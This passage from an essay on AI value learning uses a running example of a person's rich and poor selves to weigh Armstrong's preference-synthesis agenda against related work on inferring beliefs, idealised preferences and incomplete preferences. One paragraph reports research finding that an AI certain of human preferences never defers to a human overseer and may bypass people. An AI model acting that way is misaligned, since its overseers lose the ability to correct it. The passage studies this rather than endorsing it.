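They also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game where the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their actions made more sense if they thought the game ran more slowly than it did. The software worked out where a player expected each key press to take the craft and fired whichever engine would take it there under the real physics. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less.

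On a seven-point scale, players' agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant. The software overrode what players pressed in favour of what they meant, and they seem to have felt better served. A machine that books a debt adviser for somebody who asked for an accountant would be overriding the request in much the same way.

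However, the study with real players tested only this kind of assistance. Reddy and colleagues showed only in simulation that the method could recover an unknown goal. Their models of people's beliefs were also small, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the continuous tasks, while a false picture of poverty could contain thousands of separate errors.

X has never lived in poverty either, so there are no past mistakes to study. A machine could still give X a task with a known goal, such as planning a month on a low income so that every bill gets paid. If X budgets nothing for heating, the machine can attribute this to a mistake about costs rather than a preference for a cold home.

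### Later work on beliefs and goals

The more recent *Supervised Reward Inference* develops the idea of starting from known goals. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and training a learner to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a separate model of how people act. This might recover X's wish for advice, but it wouldn't necessarily identify the false belief, which the machine needs to know to restate the wish as a conditional.

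*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies similar reasoning to people's approval. It discusses an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The people judging it from a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. With information about what the judges believed, the learning system can treat their approval as approval of grasping.

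In their model, a person rates a situation by adding up its features:

$$\text{rating} = \sum_i e_i r_i,$$

where $e_i$ is how much of feature $i$ the person believes is there and $r_i$ is how much they like it. The learner knows the ratings and the beliefs, works out the likings, and applies them to the features that are really there.

X's accountant shows where this can fail. Suppose X thinks of an accountant as one unit of advice and one unit of prestige, and rates having one at 5. The values X places on advice and prestige then add up to 5, but the learner can't tell how much belongs to each. The debt charity offers advice and no prestige, so its value to X could be anything from 0 to 5, assuming X dislikes neither feature. If X also rates a grand letterhead with no advice behind it at 1, the learner can work out, without asking about any charity, that X values advice, and therefore the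 charity, at 4.

Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the features people believe they see, across everything they rate, can be combined to reproduce every mixture of features that can really occur. Their work is purely theoretical, and this result assumes that the learner knows exactly what people believe. They relax the assumption by allowing a broader model of those beliefs that can represent everything the true model can, and suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models. This is promising, but someone still has to check that the model includes the features X cares about.

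In 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still listed the fact that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour among the challenges that economists and computer scientists share. In the standard economic model it describes, people in the same observed circumstances choose differently because of shocks to their preferences that only they can see. A researcher using this model could easily mistake an unrecorded false belief for taste.

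*MA-UITD* (2026), which infers the rewards of several interacting agents, uses estimates of what each agent predicts but leaves inferring beliefs and rewards together to future work. It also warns that demonstrations contain little evidence about rewards in states that nobody visited. Reward estimates for those states come largely from the learner's built-in assumptions. In Armstrong's distant situations, almost every state is unvisited.

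### What a person would want if they knew everything

Once the machine has corrected X about the accountant, it could go on to correct X about rents, benefits, friendships and much else. It isn't obvious where the machine should stop. Some philosophers have argued that it shouldn't, because what is good for a person is whatever they would want with full information.

Brandt, from whom Hare borrowed his test, developed a version of this in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant available facts to mind. This would correct some preferences that rest on a mistaken picture very well. But a fully informed person doesn't need financial advice, so if we look at what they would want for themselves, they would no longer want an accountant's advice.

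Peter Railton avoided this problem in *Moral Realism* (1986) by asking what the informed person would want their actual, less informed self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Likewise, an informed X would want a poor X to see the debt adviser, even though the informed X could do the sums alone.

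David Sobel questioned whether there could be such an adviser in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare the lives open to X, the adviser has to know what each would be like. A written report may not be enough, for the reasons L. A. Paul later gave about becoming a parent. If the adviser instead lives each life in turn, the earlier ones affect the later ones. Nobody who remembers being rich can find out what it is like never to have had money. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but would have to remember them all at the end, and no single point of view may allow the adviser to appreciate them all. Sobel also suggested that an adviser used to much greater powers might see our lives as we see life after severe brain damage, and advise us to die.

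Connie Rosati objects in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that what a person can take in depends on their character. A timid person may be unable to appreciate a dangerous life without becoming braver, and a braver person will like it more. An adviser who could appreciate every life might therefore have to be very unlike the person being advised, who could reasonably ask why the adviser's wishes should have authority over their own good.

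These objections barely weaken the correction about the accountant, which needs only one fact that X can understand today. They are much more serious for a method that requires working out what an all-knowing X would say before deciding what X wants.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed a similar idea as a goal for a machine. The machine would act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act only where the resulting wishes agree.

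His simplest case is close to X's. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knew this and wanted to help him would give him box B. The full proposal changes how people think and what sort of people they are, as well as what they know. It also includes everybody, whereas Armstrong's synthesis is for one person.

Yudkowsky named three ways such extrapolation could go wrong. *Spread* is the degree to which it could produce many different results. *Muddle* is how much its results contradict each other. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The correction about the accountant has very little distance, since one sentence can explain it. A wish that X would form only after a thousand years of study might be so distant that X could not tell it apart from a malfunction.

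### Carlsmith on the choices left open

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that extrapolating a person's preferences requires choices that neither the facts nor the person can settle. He suspects that extrapolation appeals to people partly because they confuse it with correcting simple mistakes. In one of his examples, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy. Doggo is really an unconscious robot, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he learned this one fact. But Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want this, and she may have no facts wrong. If an idealised Harriet keeps the wish and loses the desire, it is because whoever designed the procedure chose to give priority to wishes about desires.

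Full information doesn't settle such conflicts, and it may create new ones. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to them. It's unclear whether a fully informed version of this person should have read it. After reading it, they would say the book had opened their eyes, but the altruist they are now might call it brainwashing. The order in which someone reads and experiences things may also permanently affect their values, even if they eventually get through everything.

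He takes the idea further by imagining a version of himself whose brain is the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, bouncing off tiny machines. He can't explain why to the present Joe, except to say that the patterns are a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. The present Joe would rather have a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe says would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have turned into an alien who started out as Joe.

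We can't find out by asking whether Joe would approve of the change afterwards. If somebody brainwashed him into caring only about paper clips, he might approve of that too, because it led him to devote himself to paper clips.

Joe could instead choose the procedure by his present standards. But those may conflict, and he may be mistaken about which procedures he should trust. If an improved Joe chooses the procedure, we need another procedure to improve him. Adding more checks doesn't end this regress. If ten copies of Joe think about the question for a thousand years, he can still ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a million years.

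Carlsmith allows that different procedures might converge. He doubts that many of his idealised selves would want to spend their time eating bricks, so they may broadly agree on some things even without a single answer. But he denies that these hypothetical selves can tell us what to value unless we choose to let them. This seems right for cases like Harriet's and galaxy Joe's. The objection is weaker against correcting X's wish, because nearly every procedure in which X learns the price of an accountant would lead X to the same conclusion.

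### When the corrected preference is no longer X's

But one correction can lead to another until X no longer recognises the resulting preference. Suppose X starts by wanting their accountant's advice. X learns that they couldn't afford an accountant, so they want competent advice from somebody else. Then X learns that most advisers recommend the same plan, and wants only the plan. After reading about thousands of poor people, X decides that the plan matters only because it would bring peace of mind. X then studies the lives of monks and concludes that people have most peace of mind when they own nothing. A machine acting on this last preference would give away X's remaining money.

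Each step looks like a reasonable correction, and X agrees with it at the time. But the X who asked for an accountant was hoping to manage their money, and would be horrified to lose it. Small risks of misunderstanding add up quickly here. If each correction had a 95% chance of keeping what the present X meant, and the risks were independent, the chance after 20 corrections would be

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

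One remedy is to check every corrected preference against what the present X would accept, rather than against what the previous, already corrected X accepted. The machine can give X the fact and its proposed repair in a one-step hypothetical: "You wouldn't have an accountant. Would a free debt adviser do?" X can judge this as they are now, and can also reject the monastery, even though a long course of reading would have led them to accept it.

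The drawback of this rule is that X may reject a correction they would have been grateful for years later. A stubborn X could also reject good evidence. But the machine needs X's approval only for its account of what X *wants*, not for facts about what is possible. If X insisted that there would always be an accountant, the machine still couldn't pay for one out of X's last £100, though it could keep the debt charity's number to hand.

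## Combining the three kinds in one utility function

The machine now estimates that a poor X would prefer consumption with a strength of 4. It also has X's present wish to save, with a strength of 3, and the wish for competent advice that replaced the wish for an accountant. A utility function gives each plan for X's money a single score, so the machine has to weight these three preferences. Armstrong's agenda has a rule about unfamiliar situations, but he doesn't say how to divide the weight between the rich X and the poor X, because he expects an acceptable result either way.

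### A discount for unfamiliar situations

Armstrong would give less weight to partial preferences about extreme one-step hypotheticals, such as heaven and hell, or what we should do if plants turned out to be conscious. People have no experience of these situations, and their usual concepts may no longer fit, as with the species bred to enjoy servitude. Poverty is new to X, but "rent" and "savings" would still mean roughly what X thinks they mean, so the reduction should presumably be smaller.

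Armstrong treats a lower weight as equivalent to greater uncertainty about the preference. Suppose that before asking X about something, the machine expects the strength of X's preference to be about 0, with a variance of 9. X answers 6. If the errors in X's answers have a variance of 1 and everything is normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of

$$6 \times \frac{9}{9+1} = 5.4.$$

If the situation is unfamiliar and the errors have a variance of 9, the estimate falls to $6 \times 9/18 = 3$, so the extra uncertainty has the same effect as a lower weight.

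This equivalence depends on how the machine works. If a machine maximises expected utility and assigns equal probability to X's preference having a strength of 2 or 10, it will act as though the strength were certain to be 6. The starting estimate also matters. If the machine had started from −2, because that is what most people want, the larger errors would have given an estimate of 2 instead of 3. Armstrong warns that a model's assumptions tend to dominate when the data are sparse and unreliable. Still, unlike a low weight, uncertainty gives the machine a reason to find out more.

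The method applies the discount even if the person feels certain. Armstrong wants to keep the procedure's assumptions separate from the person's, and one of his examples suggests why. *Full toy model for preference learning* describes a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins, and whose answers vary somewhat when the question is rephrased. One option there is to subtract the standard deviation of the answers from their average, so that an average weight of 6 with a standard deviation of 2 would count as 4. But this penalty depends only on how much the answers vary, regardless of the person's experience. Someone who would refuse to travel with friendly aliens however the question was phrased would get no penalty, and the online workers who refused such offers in the survey by Paul and colleagues were typically almost certain.

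It's easier to justify overriding someone's certainty about a forecast than about a wish. If someone is sure they would enjoy being a vampire, their certainty is weak evidence that they would. But someone who is sure it would be wrong to breed a species of willing slaves isn't predicting anything, so their inexperience is a weaker reason to discount what they want. The problem with concepts remains, though Armstrong has a partial remedy. People who want "natural" products usually associate the word with health, tradition and low pollution. On a space station it may be unclear what counts as natural, but a machine could still provide healthy food that doesn't pollute.

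### Whether it matters which X has priority

Let $w$ be the weight of the in-situation judgement, so that the present wish has a weight of $1-w$. If we set consumption at 0, saving is worth

$$-4w + 3(1-w) = 3 - 7w.$$

Saving is better only if $w$ is below 3/7, or about 0.43. At 0.42 the machine saves everything and at 0.44 it spends everything, although nobody could measure so precisely how much a poor X should count. The cut-off also depends on how X became poor, and falls to 1/3 after a medical bankruptcy.

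The self-forecast gets no weight of its own, because the machine has already corrected it for projection bias and used it as evidence to reach the estimate of −4. If the machine also counted the forecast of +1 as a preference, it would add a point in favour of saving only because X likes saving while rich. The wish for advice is a real preference, but X can see a debt adviser under any of these plans, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

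The discount for unfamiliarity may not affect the choice either. The in-situation judgement and the present wish are both about poverty, and if the machine halves both, saving is worth half of $3-7w$, which has the same sign as before. An uneven discount can change the choice. If the machine halves only the −4, because that is an estimate of a judgement nobody has yet made, saving wins whenever $w$ is below 0.6.

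Armstrong expects an acceptable outcome whichever X has priority. His method involves many arbitrary choices, and he hopes that any reasonable way of making them will avoid disasters, partly because a person's preferences are rarely completely opposed. For example, he suggests that an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play violent online games. He thinks a weighted sum will produce compromises like this without any special rule.

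For X, a compromise might be to pay for food and heating and save whatever is left. Suppose that a poor X would rate this mixed plan at −0.5 and that it scores +2 by X's present wish. It is then worth

$$-0.5w + 2(1-w) = 2 - 2.5w.$$

| Weight of the in-situation judgement | Saving | Mixed plan | Consumption | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.75 | 0 | Saving |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0 | Mixed plan |
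| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | Mixed plan |
| 0.7 | −1.9 | 0.25 | 0 | Mixed plan |
| 0.9 | −3.3 | −0.25 | 0 | Consumption |

The mixed plan is best for any $w$ between about 0.22 and 0.80, so the machine no longer needs a precise weight, as long as it can rule out giving either X almost no weight.

This works because the mixed plan is an unusually good compromise. If the machine spent half the money and saved half, and each score changed in proportion, the plan would score −2 and +1.5. That is half the value of saving everything at every $w$, so it could never beat both saving everything and spending everything. Paying the bills first does better because the first few pounds matter most to a poor X, while the present wish loses only a third of its value. Some choices allow no compromise. Margo's doctors can only treat her infection or not, so the answer for her could depend on a small change in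 the weights.

Armstrong also relies on general preferences that rule out bad results. Suppose X has a preference of strength 5 against becoming ill from cold, which none of the figures so far includes. X has been cold before, so this preference gets no discount. Saving everything would violate it, so saving is now worth $-2-7w$, which is below 0 for every $w$, and the mixed plan is best whenever $w$ is below 0.8. This is good support for the claim that the machine can avoid the *worst* outcomes without settling which X has priority, but it isn't a proof, and it depends on the machine having elicited the right general preference.

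The person may also have a view about $w$. Another part of *Full toy model for preference learning* describes two robots sorting objects in the same room. When asked in advance, one robot cares equally about what each of them sorts, but halfway through, it cares much more about its own sorting if it has fallen behind. If the robot has no meta-preference about which answers to use, the designers choose whether the synthesis defaults to its present answer or its expected later ones. If it strongly prefers to go by its later answers, the synthesis uses those, even though the robot wrongly expects them to match its present ones. Similarly, a general wish to defer to whoever is living the life would raise $w$, and X's specific wish to save in poverty, whatever a poor X says, would lower it.

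### Weights for past, present and future selves

Pettigrew proposes a more systematic source for the weights. A person deciding now should choose the option $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_s P(s \mid a) \sum_i \alpha_i^s\, U_i^s(a).$$

Here $s$ is one way the world could be, including what the person values at each time. $P(s \mid a)$ is how likely the person now thinks $s$ is, supposing they choose $a$. $U_i^s(a)$ is how the self at time $i$ in that world would rate the result, and $\alpha_i^s$ is that self's weight. The weight depends on how closely that self is connected to the present one. The two can be connected by shared values, memories, beliefs or ways of thinking, or by sacrifices one has made that benefit the other.

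One of Armstrong's worries is that the in-situation judgement belongs to somebody who may never exist. The formula resolves this by giving weight in $s$ only to selves that exist in $s$. The −4 therefore counts only in futures where X becomes poor, and there the rich X's judgement counts too.

The weights are harder to accept. Suppose that the rich X and the poor X share a good deal, and the poor X gets a weight of 0.4. The mixed plan is then worth 1 and saving only 0.2. But if poverty changes X's values so much that the weight falls to 0.2, the mixed plan is worth 1.5 and saving 1.6. The more poverty changes X, the less the poor X's judgement counts, even though X would probably also find that judgement harder to foresee. The poor X would still have to live in the cold flat, though one could defend the low weight by saying that a very different poor X is almost a stranger to the rich one.

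The poor X will also make decisions, but with different weights. If the poor X gives their own judgement a weight of 0.85, the mixed plan is worth −0.125 and they will prefer to spend everything. If the weights shift like this, X could again pay once to lock the account and once to open it, though Pettigrew denies that this would necessarily make X irrational. A machine acting for X throughout their life would still have to decide whose weights to use.

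The formula also depends on the decider's beliefs. The rich X thinks a poor X would rate saving at +1, which makes saving worth $3(1-w) + w = 3-2w$. This is positive for every $w$, so the rich X could give the poor X nearly all the weight and still conclude that saving is better than consumption. A machine using these weights would have to replace X's forecast with its own estimate.

Another way to set $w$ is to average X's utility function over time, an approach Armstrong considers. He says a short period gives passing urges too much influence, while a long one leaves more room for drift and manipulation. Averaging over a month would smooth out X's unusually thrifty days, but if X were rich all month, the average would contain no in-situation judgement. A lifetime average would contain one if X ever became poor. If X were rich for 30 years and poor for 10, and every year counted equally,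 $w$ would be 0.25 and the mixed plan would narrowly beat saving, by 1.375 to 1.25. With 10 rich years and 30 poor ones, $w$ would be 0.75 and the mixed plan would narrowly beat consumption. It's odd that the length of X's poverty has this effect, since a heating bill is as urgent in a short spell of poverty as in a long one.

### Leaving the comparison open

X may have no fixed rate for trading one preference off against the other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) represents such a person by several utility functions at once. One option beats another only if it is better according to all of them. X has two scores for each option, the first for the in-situation judgement and the second for the present wish: (−4, +3) for saving, (−0.5, +2) for the mixed plan and (0, 0) for consumption. None of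 the three beats another. The rule would still exclude spending the money on lottery tickets if that scored (−5, −1).

Benavoli and colleagues also consider keeping every option that is best according to at least one utility function. This is a bad rule for X. It keeps consumption, which a poor X would like most, and saving, which best satisfies X's present wish, but it discards the mixed plan because that plan isn't best by either standard.

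Researchers usually collect preference data by making people choose one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that someone forced to choose between incomparable options combines the utility functions with some weight $w$, and that this weight varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose X's weight averages 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. By their approximation, the probability that X picks saving over consumption is

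$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.4 \times (-4) + 0.6 \times 3}{0.1 \times |-4-3|}\right) = \Phi(0.29) \approx 0.61,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A learner that assumed one utility function plus random error would conclude that X slightly prefers saving and often makes mistakes. In fact X has made no mistakes. The same calculation has X choosing the mixed plan over saving about 96% of the time, and over consumption almost always. So X's inconsistency about the extremes is useful evidence, because it suggests looking for a compromise on which X's answers are steady.

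Benavoli and colleagues mainly study whether a machine will let a human overrule it. In their model, the machine can carry out a new option, do nothing, or propose the option and ask the human to decide. They prove that if the human sometimes chooses wrongly, a machine that is certain of the human's preferences will never ask. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned one utility function from 30 noisy preferences, and a machine that kept only its single best estimate never asked. People who have to choose between incomparable options look as if they are choosing wrongly, so forced choices can give a machine a reason to bypass them. If people who otherwise choose well can say that two options are incomparable, the machine no longer has this reason.

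The drawback is that when neither option beats the other, the human keeps the status quo. X's money stays in a savings account if it is already there, and X goes on spending it otherwise. Even the mixed plan can't replace either of these, because it is slightly worse than consumption by one standard and slightly worse than saving by the other. Leaving X's preferences incomplete avoids inventing a weight, but it can also mean rejecting a compromise that most weights would favour and keeping the default, which is usually whatever the rich X set up.

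Researchers also disagree about whether incomplete preferences are safe to act on. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such preferences make an agent play strictly dominated strategies, which leave it worse off by all its standards than it could have been. For example, a machine might swap a savings account with a £10 bonus for a spending plan, because it finds the two incomparable, and then swap the plan for an account without the bonus. X has then lost £10 by either standard. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* denies that such agents have to behave like this and presents theorems in their defence. The machine could avoid this particular loss by remembering what it had given up and refusing anything worse.

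A less drastic option is to allow a range of weights. Pettigrew represents people whose values are too vague for one utility function by a set of functions. They prefer one outcome to another only if every function in the set gives it higher utility. Suppose X can't give an exact $w$ but accepts that it lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Saving is then worth between −1.2 and 0.9, and the mixed plan between 0.5 and 1.25. The mixed plan is better at every $w$ in the range. A set of functions preserves this information, but we couldn't recover it from the two ranges of values alone, because they overlap. X can therefore have a definite preference for the mixed plan without having one between saving and consumption. Pettigrew leaves open how to combine the sets of different selves, but this may not matter much for X if the Xs roughly agree on the range.

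### Too many hand-made parts

Charlie Steiner likes Armstrong's outline better than most proposals for value learning, but he objects in *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* that it is still mainly a list of parts designed by humans. Image recognition researchers designed features by hand for years, until larger models with more computing power and almost no hand-made features did better. Steiner suspects that value learning could go the same way.

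This is a reasonable objection to estimating a poor X's judgement with hand-made formulas. A large model trained on the lives of people who lost their money might well give a better estimate than −4. It's less clear how the model would help with $w$. It could predict which weight X would choose if asked, but we would still need a reason to let the X who answers decide for the other X. A commenter on Steiner's post also worried that people would be less willing to accept a utility function if they couldn't understand where it came from.

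Steiner is particularly suspicious of meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out. Suppose X, while rich, says that the machine should "always listen to my wiser self", probably meaning the rich self. If the machine took this literally, $w$ would be 0 and a poor X would have no heating. Armstrong's method has some protection against this, because a weak meta-preference can't cancel a strong preference, but X might hold this meta-preference strongly.

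He also complains that the method repeatedly collects isolated judgements, with no model of the person to make them consistent. He would prefer the machine to build an explicit model of the human and treat preferences as objects within it. Such a model could take into account *why* X says they would save. Steiner mentions that people say foolish things about remote situations to preserve their self-image, and X is proud of being thrifty.

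A commenter replied that all this is a problem of generalisation, which researchers will have to solve anyway before they can build very capable AI. Steiner answered that generalisation covers several different problems. A system that has learned to write the numbers from 0 to 20 in binary may handle new examples in that range and still fail on 33. Learning good answers from flawed examples, as a machine would have to do with X's forecasts, is harder still. And people who agree about every ordinary case can disagree completely about a utopia, so their answers about ordinary cases don't determine how to extend those answers to unfamiliar ones.

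The commenter proposed that the machine find every reasonable generalisation of a person's answers, invent cases where these disagree, and ask the person about them. This is sensible for many purposes, but it conflicts with Armstrong's discount, because the cases that separate the generalisations will often be strange, and the person's answers about strange cases deserve little weight. Steiner fears that the machine would ask people the hardest questions and treat their answers as strong evidence. The machine could reduce the conflict by choosing the most familiar case that separates two generalisations. For example, to find out whether X values saving for its own sake or for the children, it could ask about a tight month instead of a life of poverty.

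### Whether the discount protects the status quo

People have more experience of how things are than of how they could be, so one might object that the discount is a bias against change. Suppose X could move abroad. X has a preference of strength 3 for staying near their friends and one of strength 4 for the life they imagine in the new country. Without the discount, X should go. If the machine halves the preference for the unfamiliar life, that preference counts for 2 and X should stay.

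The discount can also favour change. Somebody who hates their job with a strength of 3 and fears life abroad with a strength of 4 should stay if the machine counts both in full. If it halves the weight of the fear, they should go. So the discount favours whatever the person's familiar preferences favour, which is not always the status quo. The discount is a greater risk for people who have adapted to a bad situation. If they no longer mind it, their familiar preferences give them no reason to leave, and the discount weakens any hopes they have for something better.

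Armstrong could reply that most hopes for an unfamiliar life include familiar parts. Someone who has never lived in a democracy may still know what it is like to fear the police, and the machine needn't discount their preference not to be afraid. This reply is good if the machine divides hopes into such parts, but it works less well for a hope that is new as a whole, such as a wish for a kind of equality the person has never seen. For these hopes, the method must either rely on some inexperienced people's convictions or underrate reforms that later turn out well.

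### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a deeper objection, because they doubt that a machine should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They describe someone choosing between a democratic country with a risk of severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The two countries are good or bad in such different ways that the person may prefer neither and still not find them equally good. A single utility function can't represent this. They accept that one number is often enough for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how to trade quality against cost.

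Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which people evaluate the options by several standards, trade those standards off as far as they can in that context, and then act. In X's case, the figures of −4 and +3 don't show why either X wants anything. If the machine knew that the poor X wanted a warm flat and the rich X wanted money for the children, it could look for a heating grant and leave the savings alone. Reasons like these are probably more useful for coming up with a mixed plan than for calculating its score.

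They also object to averaging across the times of a person's life because it leaves open how to weight each time and ignores the practical unity that makes somebody one person. X has one life to plan and might reasonably refuse to treat it as a negotiation between a rich stranger and a poor one. But this doesn't remove the disagreement between what X wants now and what X would want in poverty.

Armstrong agrees that human preferences are far from being a utility function. He wants to construct one because utility functions seem more stable than other goals when a system modifies itself, and he would rather not let people's preferences drift. This is a stronger reason to give a utility function to a very powerful machine than to an assistant that only manages X's money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead favour an assistant that helps X make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which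 option is better. That seems right as long as X can choose. But if X is in hospital and can't choose when the heating bill is due, whatever the assistant does will favour one of X's preferences over the other.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual training methods use preference data that stays fixed after researchers collect it, while a deployed model's user and the world keep changing. A machine that learned X's preferences when X was rich would have this problem once X became poor. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences have several layers, covering different lengths of time and levels of abstraction, and that it is unclear which layer has authority. Updating the data wouldn't settle which layer has it, since a newly poor X's latest preference could misrepresent a commitment that X has held for decades.

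*Positive Alignment* (2026) goes further and suggests that standards suited to a machine's role may sometimes override preferences. For X, a standard such as "keep the client warm before building savings" would produce the mixed plan without any $w$. It would do so even if both Xs objected, which is hard to justify when the money is X's own and nobody else is at risk.

*Position* (2026) argues that AI should follow what people aspire to on reflection instead of their aggregated preferences, and that even coherent preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. Its examples are about AI behavior, such as being accurate when users would rather be flattered. In X's case, spending could reflect an aspiration as much as saving could, though saving sounds more like one. The rich X came to aspire to save while living in a warm house, and a poor X who reflected just as much could aspire to keep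 the children healthy through the winter.

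## Avoiding situations where the preferences give no clear answer

The rich X and the poor X disagree about money, but both know what it means to save money or to be cold. In situations where even that much is unclear, the synthesis may give an ambiguous result. Armstrong thinks this ambiguity may itself be a reason to avoid those situations.

### Lossy uploads

Armstrong's example is a world of lossy uploads, computer copies of people that seem much like the originals but aren't identical to them. He later added that uploading might end death and most suffering, but it might also change people's personalities, or make them lose their memories over a year and rely on stored images and videos instead.

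We can't settle this case by choosing which of X's preferences to trust. An uploaded X would probably say that it was X and that life was good, but this is X's in-situation judgement only if the upload is X, which is the point in doubt. The biological X might now wish not to be replaced by something that merely resembles them. To act on that wish, the machine would need to know how much resemblance is enough, and X may never have had a view about that.

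Scanning the upload more closely could reveal exactly what it had lost, but not whether the rest was enough. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, the philosopher Williams separates cases where an agent ought to do something but can't know what it is from cases where it is indeterminate what the agent ought to do. Lossy uploads may be the second kind. If so, asking X more questions would only make X invent an answer. Armstrong advises avoiding such a world, because it may have lost human flourishing altogether.

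He doesn't mean that the machine should avoid everything strange. A world with spaceships, uploads and today's morality is only our world with better technology. A world with voluntary human slaves might need no new technology, but it raises the same problem as the species bred to enjoy servitude. X's poverty is unfamiliar to X but not ambiguous in this sense.

### When a concept stops applying

The features we associate with plants could turn out not to occur together, as happens with the concept of slavery. Plants have leaves and roots, and they don't mind being mowed. If botanists discovered that grass was conscious, it would still have leaves and roots, but it might not be a plant in the sense people had in mind when they decided that mowing was harmless.

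The qualities people associate with "natural" can also occur separately, since meat grown in a vat could be healthy and clean without being traditional. Sometimes a machine can still work out what a person cares about. For example, one opponent of genetic engineering may dislike only the technique and be content if breeders get the same crop by selection, while another may distrust any such thorough redesign of crops and object to both.

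The immediate choice can be easy even when a concept fails. *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* quotes a scene by Douglas Adams in which an animal invites diners to eat it. One diner calls this heartless, and another replies that it's better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten. The second diner has a point, but it doesn't settle whether we should breed such animals or change their desires once they exist. Armstrong prefers vat-grown meat to such animals, and robots without consciousness to willing slaves.

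Armstrong suggested that standard machine learning could turn partial preferences into rankings of every possible world. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophical side of AI alignment, doubts that a machine could do this for some preferences. For example, he values positive conscious experiences but has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. He considers this a very hard philosophical problem, and would try to understand what people do when they "do philosophy" so that an AI could learn to do it too.

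Armstrong replied that the problem belongs to symbol grounding, and agreed that standard machine learning can't yet solve it. That may be the right place for it in the agenda, but putting it there doesn't make it easier. Armstrong grounds a person's symbols by using what happens in their head to predict things in the outside world. In ordinary life, it hardly matters whether "happy" refers to a feeling, a smile or a state of the brain, because they tend to occur together. An upload may smile without having a brain, so we can't use this method to determine whether it is happy.

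Avoiding such situations would give philosophers more time to think about them. A machine that can't tell whether a new kind of system would be conscious can decline to build it. But octopuses already exist, so the machine can't avoid the question of whether they are conscious.

### How large the penalty should be

In the agenda, an ambiguous extreme situation gets a slight intrinsic penalty, which other considerations can outweigh. The designers add this penalty themselves, and *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* acknowledges that it overrides the person to some extent, since the person may have no preference for avoiding such situations. The penalty can make a neutral world bad, whereas the discount for unfamiliar situations only moves preferences towards zero.

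Armstrong gives no formula for the penalty, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose there are two reasonable views of what it takes for X to survive. The machine averages a world's scores on the two views and subtracts a tenth of the gap between them.

| World | If X's memories and character are enough | If X needs a living body | Average | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's world | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
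| Spaceships with today's morality | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lossy uploads | 30 | −15 | 7.5 | 3 |

The penalty makes the machine choose the spaceships instead of the uploads. If a plague were about to kill everyone who kept their body, the other two worlds would score far less than 3, and the machine would upload people despite the penalty.

If the machine subtracted a penalty of less than a thirtieth of the gap, it would choose the uploads even without a plague. Armstrong originally advised avoiding the lossy uploads entirely, but a slight penalty may well be too small to stop the machine from choosing a world without death.

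A reader of Armstrong's post gave an argument for the penalty based on the mistakes a maximising machine would make. If the machine underrates a strange world, it stays where it is and misses an opportunity. If it overrates one, it goes there. Suppose today's world is worth 5 and there are 20 strange worlds, each really worth 0, and the machine has an independent 10% chance of overrating each of them at 10. The probability that it overrates at least one is

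$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88,$$

so it will probably give up a world worth 5 for a world worth 0. The reader thought that a machine that kept track of its uncertainty about every estimate wouldn't need a separate rule. Four years later, Armstrong said he believed he agreed.

This argument is good when the machine might be wrong about a fact, such as how much memory an upload loses. It's weaker if there is no fact about whether the upload is X, because then there is no true value for the machine to overestimate. Armstrong's more general reason is that we should be prudent when we define our values, and that if we are ever reckless, it should be later, when we act on them.

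### Concept extrapolation

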